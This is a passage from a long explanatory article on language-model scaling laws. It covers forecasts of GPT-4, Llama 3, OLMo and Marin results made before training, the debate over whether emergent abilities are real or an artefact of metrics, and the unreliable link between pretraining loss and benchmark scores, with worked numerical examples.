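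But the gap between loss and usefulness can also work against scaling. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* notes that test loss need not be correlated with performance, and that scaling can keep working technically while the average user notices slower improvement, which makes releasing the next size of model a gamble. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of thresholds in spending on running a model, though its author isn't sure they exist. For example, a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. If pretraining has similar thresholds, the value of lowering the loss by another 0.05 depends on whether doing so crosses one, and neither the 2020 law nor the 2022 law shows where they are.

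## GPT-4 and other forecasts made before training

When DeepMind tested its scaling law on Chinchilla, it predicted only which of two models would do better. A stricter test is to write down a large model's score before the model exists, then compare it with the result. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and the open research project Marin have since published similar forecasts, though it isn't clear that all of them were made before the results were known.

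### GPT-4's loss

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), extensive tuning at GPT-4's scale was too expensive, so OpenAI developed training methods that behave predictably across scales and used small models to check them. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to results from small models and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute.

None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI used no partial results from the large run. If Forethought's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 is right, the largest of the small models used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, half as much as GPT-2.

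OpenAI measured the loss on its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss lies on the curve in the published chart. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. A problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that work. Across a set of problems, the average negative logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law in compute:

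−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Hard problems dominate this measure. Suppose a model has pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems. The negative logarithms are 0.105 and 2.303, and their average is 1.20. Doubling the second pass rate to 20% would lower the average by 0.35, while raising the first to 100% would lower it by only about 0.05. If a model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the negative logarithm is infinite, so OpenAI could apply the law only to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts.

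OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before training ended, it registered a forecast for each group, using only information available before training began and models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other five forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

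OpenAI acknowledges that success on a single problem can fall as models grow, and that some abilities remain hard to predict. Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a task that involves judging whether a gamble was sensible given the odds, regardless of its outcome. The task came from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. The company published no forecasts for GPT-4's well-known exam results, such as its score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

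### From loss to accuracy in two steps

Scores on many tests are harder to forecast than scores on HumanEval. On questions with four options, small models get about 25% right by guessing, so their scores show no trend. Developers therefore first forecast a measure that improves smoothly even while accuracy stays at the level of guessing.

First, researchers measure how much probability each small model gives to the correct answers. The average negative logarithm of this probability, usually adjusted for the length of the answer, is the task loss. They fit a curve relating task loss to compute and extend it to the large model's compute. Second, they fit an S-shaped curve relating task loss to accuracy, which is flat near the accuracy of random guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. They use this curve to convert the large model's forecast task loss into a forecast accuracy.

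For an invented example, let the task loss be 1.30 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, with a floor of 0.50, and let each tenfold increase in compute remove 30% of the loss above the floor. The S-curve for a test with four options might be:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10 × (task loss − 0.70)))

| Compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.300 | 25% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.060 | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 0.892 | 35% |
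| 10²² | 0.774 | 49% |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 0.634 | 74% |

The two smallest models score almost the same, but their task losses differ clearly. If the large model's true task loss is 0.684, which is 0.05 above the forecast, the S-curve gives an accuracy of 65%, nine points below the forecast. A 7% error in the first step becomes a 14% error in the second. The same error in task loss matters much less near the top of the curve, where a loss of 0.45 gives 94% accuracy and a loss of 0.40 gives 96%.

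The second step can go wrong even when the first is perfect. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. A model that assigns 30% probability to the correct option and no more than 25% to any other gets the question right. A larger model might assign 35% to the correct option and 40% to a wrong one, and so get the question wrong despite having a lower task loss.

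### Llama 3 405B

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta applied the two steps to Llama 3 405B, its largest model at the time. For the first step, it used small models trained with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Llama 3 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3,800 times as much as the largest of these. For the second step, the S-curve for accuracy, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, the biggest of which had used roughly a fiftieth of Llama 3 405B's compute. The accuracy curve therefore needed much less extrapolation than the loss curve, but it combined models with different training data and tokenizers.

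Meta shows the outcome for one test, ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the model's final performance. But accuracy on this test is fairly easy to forecast. After fine-tuning, the 405B model scored 96.9%, close to the flat top of the S-curve, where even a sizeable error in the predicted task loss changes the predicted accuracy very little.

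Meta also used the same small runs to help choose the model's size. The results suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion. But not everything carried over from smaller models. Ending pretraining on practice problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, raised the 8-billion-parameter version's score on similar problems by 24%, while the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

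### The OLMo model ladder

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) published their prediction error for every task they chose to forecast. They forecast the performance of two models from the Allen Institute's open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They based the forecasts on a "ladder" of 16 small models, made by training four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for four different lengths of time. Together the small models used about 1% of the compute of the two targets. If compute is estimated in the usual way, as proportional to parameters times training tokens, the 7B model took about 80 times the compute of the largest ladder run, and the 13B model about 200 times.

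The first step used the form of the 2022 law, which has separate terms for parameters and tokens, because these models were trained on far more text than the Chinchilla split recommends. The table shows the difference between forecast and actual accuracy.

| Task | Error for 7B (points) | Error for 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
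| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts for the two ARC tests failed because the fitted curves overestimated the task loss, so both models did better than expected. The team left out BoolQ and Winogrande because their scores were too noisy. On BoolQ, the first step was 11.4% off for the 7B model, but the final accuracy forecast was only 1.8% off because the errors happened to cancel. A single accurate forecast, like Meta's on ARC-Challenge, is therefore weak evidence that both steps worked.

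Noise accounts for part of the pattern. Tasks whose task loss fluctuated more near the end of the largest ladder run tended to have larger errors in the second step. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, compared with 14,042 for MMLU. *Signal and Noise* (2025) generalizes this idea, using a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio to judge in advance whether small models can predict results on it.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried a version of task loss that takes the wrong answers into account. It predicted accuracy somewhat better in the second step, but its values were so close together that small errors in predicting it led to much larger errors in accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% correct. For the 13B model on ARC-Challenge, a 4.7% error in the first step became a 19.5% error in accuracy.

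When the forecast used loss on ordinary web text instead of task loss, its error for the 7B model fell from 10.4 points to 0.9 on ARC-Challenge but rose from 1.2 to 3.7 on HellaSwag. Picking the best measure for each task would make the forecasts look very accurate, but nobody knows which measure is best until the large model has been trained.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Marin has produced the cleanest test of a loss forecast so far. Its *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained by one fixed procedure, which sets the model size, learning rate and other settings for any compute budget. The team registered a forecast for the largest run, with 25 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP, based on runs that used at most 1/300 of that compute. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

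A model's loss changes slowly with scale, but the 0.2% error was still small compared with the change that the team had to predict. By DeepMind's 2022 formula, a 300-fold increase in compute to 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.44, while 0.2% of the final loss is about 0.004, or around a hundredth of that change.

The project then tried a different kind of model, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives a preregistered loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. According to a summary published with his post, the run achieved a lower loss. The forecast's accuracy depends on how much lower, since a loss far below the forecast would also be a miss.

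Accuracy remains harder to forecast. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score, which was 25.9%, after the models had been trained. An ordinary curve fitted to models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP missed by 13 percentage points, and adding models with up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12. The small models solved almost none of the problems, so their scores contained hardly any information about the trend.

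To address this, the team made the problems easier by varying amounts. In one version, the model sees a worked solution with some of the words blanked out. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. The researchers then fitted a single S-curve in which more help and more compute both raise accuracy, and used it to forecast how a large model would score with no help. In a variant where a stronger model influences the choice of each token, the forecast from models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP came within 3 points of the actual score.

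Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) question whether two steps are necessary. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they fit accuracy directly to compute and find that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy well when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. Bhagia's team had tried a one-step fit and found average errors of more than 30 points. The OLMo ladder varied the ratio of tokens to parameters tenfold, which may explain some of the disagreement, although Krajewski and colleagues also extend their law to other ratios.

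In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts of pass rates for Pythia-12B, an older open model, were useful only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of Pythia-12B's compute. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast extrapolated across three orders of magnitude. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most of these methods have not been tried on the hardest reasoning tests, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

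### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The forecasts differ in how far they reached and in whether anyone could have caught a failure.

| Forecast | Compute of target relative to largest fitted model | When the developer fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | 10,000 times or more | Shortly after the run began |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 1,000 times or more | Before training ended |
| Llama 3 405B, ARC-Challenge | 3,800 times (first step) | No date given |
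| OLMo 2 13B, eight tasks | 200 times | No advance registration claimed |
| Delphi, loss | 300 times | Before the run |

OpenAI published its forecasts together with the results, so outsiders have only the company's word that the forecasts came first. There is no particular reason to doubt this. Selective publication is a more serious worry, because a company could have left a failed forecast out of its report without anyone knowing. Meta shows only one of the many benchmarks it ran. The accounts with large errors come from open research groups, which have less to lose commercially from a wrong forecast. Harder tasks may explain some of that contrast, but it is also what one would expect if companies publish mainly their successes.

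Public registration solves this problem because it makes missed forecasts as visible as accurate ones. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before training future large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It does not appear to have published such a register for its later models.

The recipe claim depends most on whether developers held the recipe constant. OpenAI states that it trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4, but it did not disclose the method or GPT-4's size and data. The OLMo ladder used the same data mixture as its targets, and the team derived the small models' settings from those of the 7B model. But the 13B model's peak learning rate was three times the 7B model's, whereas learning rates within the ladder fell with size. Delphi is the clearest case because a rule written down beforehand determined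 every setting.

An earlier Marin run did need a change. Marin reports that its 8-billion-parameter recipe mostly transferred to 32 billion parameters, but the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps and the researchers had to alter the setup partway through. This is direct evidence that a recipe can break with only four times the parameters. However, Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the model returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens after the change. Delphi later covered more than four orders of magnitude with a single procedure.

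GPT-4 and Delphi are both evidence against the idea that every tenfold increase in scale needs a new training recipe. OpenAI's methods for predictable training were an innovation, but OpenAI says the same methods worked across four tenfold increases. However, the best-documented evidence stops at 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute, and the evidence from larger runs comes from companies that chose what to disclose.

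The evidence that abilities can be forecast is thinner at any scale, because the methods need small models that already show some sign of success. Bhagia and colleagues faced this problem when they asked models to answer MMLU questions with a letter, because the ladder models could only guess in that format. The 7B model's accuracy began to rise sharply about 70,000 steps into a run of 928,000. The team forecast its final score to within 0.3 points, but only by fitting the second step to results from the first half of the same run.

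## Abilities that appeared suddenly

Sudden gains like the 7B OLMo 2 model's on MMLU also appear between models of different sizes. On some tests, scores stay at chance while models grow tenfold or more, then rise well above it, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout. If such jumps are real, a laboratory can correctly forecast its next model's loss and still be surprised by what the model can do.

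### The list of 137 abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the ability. Most of the paper's examples come from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The last column of the table compares each model with the next smaller one in its family.

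| Task | First model clearly above chance | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | 2 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 times |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | about 40 times |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |

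The models compared are far apart in compute. For example, Gopher's score on TruthfulQA rose above chance somewhere within a fortyfold increase in compute. There was no model in between, so a gradual rise would have looked the same as a jump.

The Word in Context test bears on the limits claim because a larger model gained an ability that had seemed to need a different method. When GPT-3 failed the test, OpenAI's researchers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design. Its 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, did not score above chance, but the 540-billion-parameter version, trained on the same number of tokens with about nine times the compute, did.

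Abilities can also appear at a smaller scale when a model is better designed or trained. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did no better than chance on those tasks, even though they were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as reasons, but testing each difference separately would have cost too much.

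Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, 7 tasks from other papers and 12 methods that help only large models. One of these methods is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Counting MMLU as a single test would reduce the total to 87. Two of the researchers classified the BIG-bench tasks by hand, because any fixed rule for "near-random" would also have been arbitrary.

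### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, with constants c and α (α is negative here). The probability of getting one token right is e raised to minus the loss:

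p = e^(−(N/c)^α)

This probability rises smoothly as the model grows. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has K tokens and mistakes are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^K. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
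| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three mistakes per answer but raises the score to only 11%, while going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes one and a half more and adds 49 points. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. The weakest model in the table gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test and appear to lack the ability completely.

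Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. On a two-option question, a model that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.45 to 0.55 goes from no credit to full credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in neighbouring tokens are not independent, and they use the formula as an approximation. Its main prediction is that a jump should disappear when one scores the same answers in proportion to the number of correct tokens, and this is easy to check.

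### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

They tried this on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. When only fully correct answers counted, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance. The probability of a correct answer fell roughly geometrically with its length, as the formula predicts.

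"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analyzed published results for BIG-bench. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had marked as emergent appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the correct option has the highest probability. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those metrics. A more direct test compared two metrics on the same LaMDA tasks. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer.

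Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result by having networks classify several handwritten characters and giving credit only if all were right. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not how many of the 137 abilities arose that way.

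Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that LaMDA's loss on the correct answers improved while its accuracy was still near chance. They also rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare overlapping strings of words, and the jumps remained. But in Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, BLEU and ROUGE drop sharply when the error per token rises slightly, so a metric that gives partial credit can still produce a jump.

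### When only the whole answer counts

A smooth metric can also miss what a user cares about. In an essay on emergence, Niroula cites Wei's point that arithmetic requires exact answers. If 381 is given as the sum of 250 and 130, two of its three digits are correct, but the answer is still wrong. Niroula adds that performance on most problems people care about, such as medical diagnosis, depends non-linearly on the error per token.

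This reply accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' view that the model itself improves gradually, but denies that the jump is an illusion. A program that runs is far more useful than one with a single fatal typing error, so steady improvement per token can give the user a sudden gain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent? (2025)* makes the related point that the dispute is also about what a metric means for actual mastery of the task. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds at which small improvements make a large difference.

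### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps that still appear under a smooth metric in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Working at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, they trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets. This gave them many more points on the curve than the 2022 comparisons had. They plotted each score against that copy's loss.

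Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores. On eight datasets, the scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam test), and GSM8K in English and Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth metrics. The average probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The team therefore counts only scores below 0.75 as real improvement,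 and no model scored that low before the threshold. This weakens the LaMDA evidence, because part of a smooth improvement in Brier score can come from a model merely becoming less confident in its guesses.

These results are the best evidence against the idea that metrics alone explain emergence, but Du and colleagues tested smooth metrics on only two of the four datasets, both multiple-choice exams. The multiple-choice format alone does not explain the flat stretch, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues had described emergence as both sharp and unpredictable. The bend that Du and colleagues found is hard to predict but not especially sharp, since scores rose gradually after the threshold.

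Their definition makes an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. With η for the threshold, and the score rescaled so that guessing counts as zero:

score = 0 if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η

If a test score stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, and rises as the loss falls further, then a smooth scaling law produces a threshold in size or compute. In an invented example, the loss starts at 2.70, the threshold is 2.20, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above a floor of 1.70. The loss falls to 2.40, then 2.19, then 2.04, so the score stays at chance after the first increase, barely rises after the second, and improves clearly only after the third. Someone who watched only the test might conclude after the first increase that scaling had failed, although the loss was falling as predicted.

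The 2.2 figure holds only for that team's text and tokenizer, so it cannot be compared with the losses that OpenAI links to particular abilities. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may not cross any new thresholds.

### Predicting a jump in advance

Finding a smooth metric after the fact is much easier than making a forecast. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense.

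OpenAI's advance forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval results covered only problems that its small models could sometimes solve. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues studied tasks on which small models were still guessing. They fine-tuned these models, or trained them further on examples of the task, which made the ability appear in weaker models. More examples shifted the jump to even weaker ones. They measured this shift for different amounts of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated to almost none to estimate where the jump would come without fine-tuning.

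They checked the method on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger open models had already jumped above chance. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether a model with up to four times the compute would score above chance. A fourfold increase is less than one tenfold step, whereas OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval covered a factor of a thousand.

Another approach assumes no particular curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of other training runs to learn how test scores tend to develop. From the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the remaining scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for ordinary S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. They also gave the network the loss on individual tokens, which improved its predictions.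 Two models with the same average loss can differ in which tokens they predict well. However, the method needs early scores from the run itself, so a laboratory cannot use it before training starts to predict whether a larger model will gain an ability.

### Scores that get worse

Some scores fall as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. On TruthfulQA, larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat common human falsehoods. A model that imitates its training text more closely also imitates the text's mistakes, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean more truthful answers.

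A falling score can also turn around, as the scores of OpenAI's models on Hindsight Neglect did with GPT-4. Researchers call this U-shaped scaling.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Both sides agree that a harsh metric can make gradual progress look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. It is still unclear how many jumps remain under a suitable smooth metric, and why. In October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested. That same month, Lourie and colleagues wrote that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity of task scores but not eliminate it, citing Du's results among others.

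*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models (2025)* reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several smooth measures, including word length and the range of vocabulary. The paper interprets these changes as a real reorganisation inside the models. But an abrupt change in vocabulary is not the same as a new ability to solve problems, and small models cannot show what happens at the scale of PaLM.

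*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities (2025)* trained models to add numbers and repeated the training with different random seeds, which change the random choices made during training but not the model's size or data. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around one average. To check whether exact-match scoring had caused this, the paper replaced it with the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The clusters remained under this measure, which changes smoothly but is high whenever any token is badly predicted, just as one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

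Michaud and colleagues offer one possible explanation for real jumps. Predicting text may require many separate small skills, and larger networks have room to learn more of them. A task that needs several skills becomes possible only when the model has learned the last one. The loss averages over a huge number of skills, so it can fall smoothly even if the model learns each one abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues call the hypothesis interesting but leave open whether it explains emergence.

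If the random seed determines whether a model of a given size learns a skill, a model family with only one training run per size may show a jump that would not appear at the same size with other seeds. Laboratories rarely repeat their largest runs, so they may not be able to tell whether a new ability came from the extra compute or from a lucky seed.

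## From pretraining loss to task performance

To find out how common sudden jumps and falling scores are, researchers have to compare loss with scores across many tasks and models. Several teams have done this since 2022, and their results disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Some studied average scores, some single tests, and some the probability a model gives to the right answer.

### Predicting an average

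The most encouraging result comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of text, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The amount of text ranged from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on held-out text from C4 and related it to the model's average error, the share of questions it got wrong, over a set of tasks:

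error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Since e^L is the perplexity, the formula is also a power law in perplexity. If k and ε are 1 and γ is the length of the answer, it becomes the all-or-nothing scoring rule used in the argument that metrics create jumps.

On this curve, a cut of a given size in the loss removes more error as the loss falls. With invented constants of ε = 0.75, k = 3 and γ = 1, a loss of 3.0 gives an error of 60%, a loss of 2.5 gives 50%, and a loss of 2.0 gives 34%, so the first cut of 0.5 removes 10 points of error and the second removes 16. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, but the greater effect of each cut on error partly offsets this.

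To forecast a large model's performance, the team first predicted its loss from its compute and its ratio of tokens to parameters, then converted the loss into an average error. The loss forecasts were within 0.7% for two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens and one with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. These forecasts came from experiments that used about 1/300 of the target runs' compute. Forecasting average error required experiments with more compute, about 1/20 of the target's. When both models were trained on RedPajama, the average error forecast was off by 3.6% of the true error for the smaller model and 0.05% for the larger one.

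The 0.05% figure is probably partly due to luck. The table shows the same forecast for 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on each collection, with misses given as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
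| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

An 80% miss on HellaSwag means that if a model actually got 30% of the questions wrong, the forecast was 54% or 6%. Forecasts of the average across many tests are fairly accurate because misses in opposite directions cancel and averaging reduces the noise from single tests.

The forecast also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the forecast's error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. By the usual rule for compute, the target model had used about 24 times as much as that model and about 280 times as much as the next largest. So the average was predictable over a little more than one tenfold increase in compute, but much less predictable over two and a half.

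The choice of tasks also helped. The team started with 46 and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. This filter is a reasonable way to avoid measuring noise, and the team reports that adding tasks such as MMLU, where its models were close to guessing, does not invalidate the results. But the filter also excludes many of the tasks for which a forecast would be most interesting.

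### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks individually. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Eighteen tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the other 28, as the loss improved, scores fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose along an S-shaped curve.

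The 61% of tasks counted as irregular include some on which performance does improve with scale. Lourie and colleagues put the S-shaped group in this category because results from small models give little indication of where the rise will come. Many of the models were also too weak for the harder tests, and a larger set of models might have produced curves in place of some of the flat lines. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another team might arrive at a somewhat different percentage. Still, irregular results were easy to find among well-known tests and ordinary training datasets.

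Their other findings are more troubling for anyone who uses loss to choose between models. Models trained on different text have to be compared by their loss on the same text, and there is no obvious choice of text. With loss measured on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama fell on the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. With loss measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared far better, reaching higher scores at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

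Both comparisons used the same models and scores, and only the text used to measure loss changed. The results probably differed because RedPajama contains a lot of source code, while C4 is mostly English web pages. Training on RedPajama therefore lowers the loss on code but does little to improve answers to questions about everyday life.

Details of the test can matter just as much. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's models with 200 saved copies of models from DataDecide, a separate project that trained models of 20 million to a billion parameters on various collections. The two projects shared ten tasks, and on three of them the trends differed clearly:

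- On CommonsenseQA, the scores of Gadre's models rose and fell, while the DataDecide models followed a clean curve. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer options.
- On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend, because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend did appear among Gadre's models, whose losses varied more.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise differed.

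The Social IQa test had a more basic fault. The software that Gadre's team used came with wrong answers marked as correct, so the comparison's conclusions exclude that test. Some of the irregularity in published scores presumably comes from similar errors and is not evidence about scaling. Lourie's team similarly limits its verdict to current practice and says that better measurement may yet make these laws reliable.

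### The probability of the wrong answers

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast even when the answer key has no errors. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examines each step in calculating a score to find where the relationship with compute weakens.

On a multiple-choice question, a model first assigns the correct option a probability out of everything it could write next. The scoring program then considers only the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and marks the question as right if the correct option has the highest probability. The rescaled probability and the mark therefore depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too, while the original probability depends only on the correct option.

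The invented figures below are for four models answering the same four-option question. The task loss is calculated from the probability in the second column, and the Brier score (lower is better) is calculated from the rescaled probabilities.

| Model | Correct option | Three wrong options | Task loss | Correct option after rescaling | Brier score | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 | 2.30 | 33% | 0.60 | right |
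| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.61 | 40% | 0.62 | wrong |
| Large, version A | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.92 | 40% | 0.48 | right |
| Large, version B | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.92 | 40% | 0.62 | wrong |

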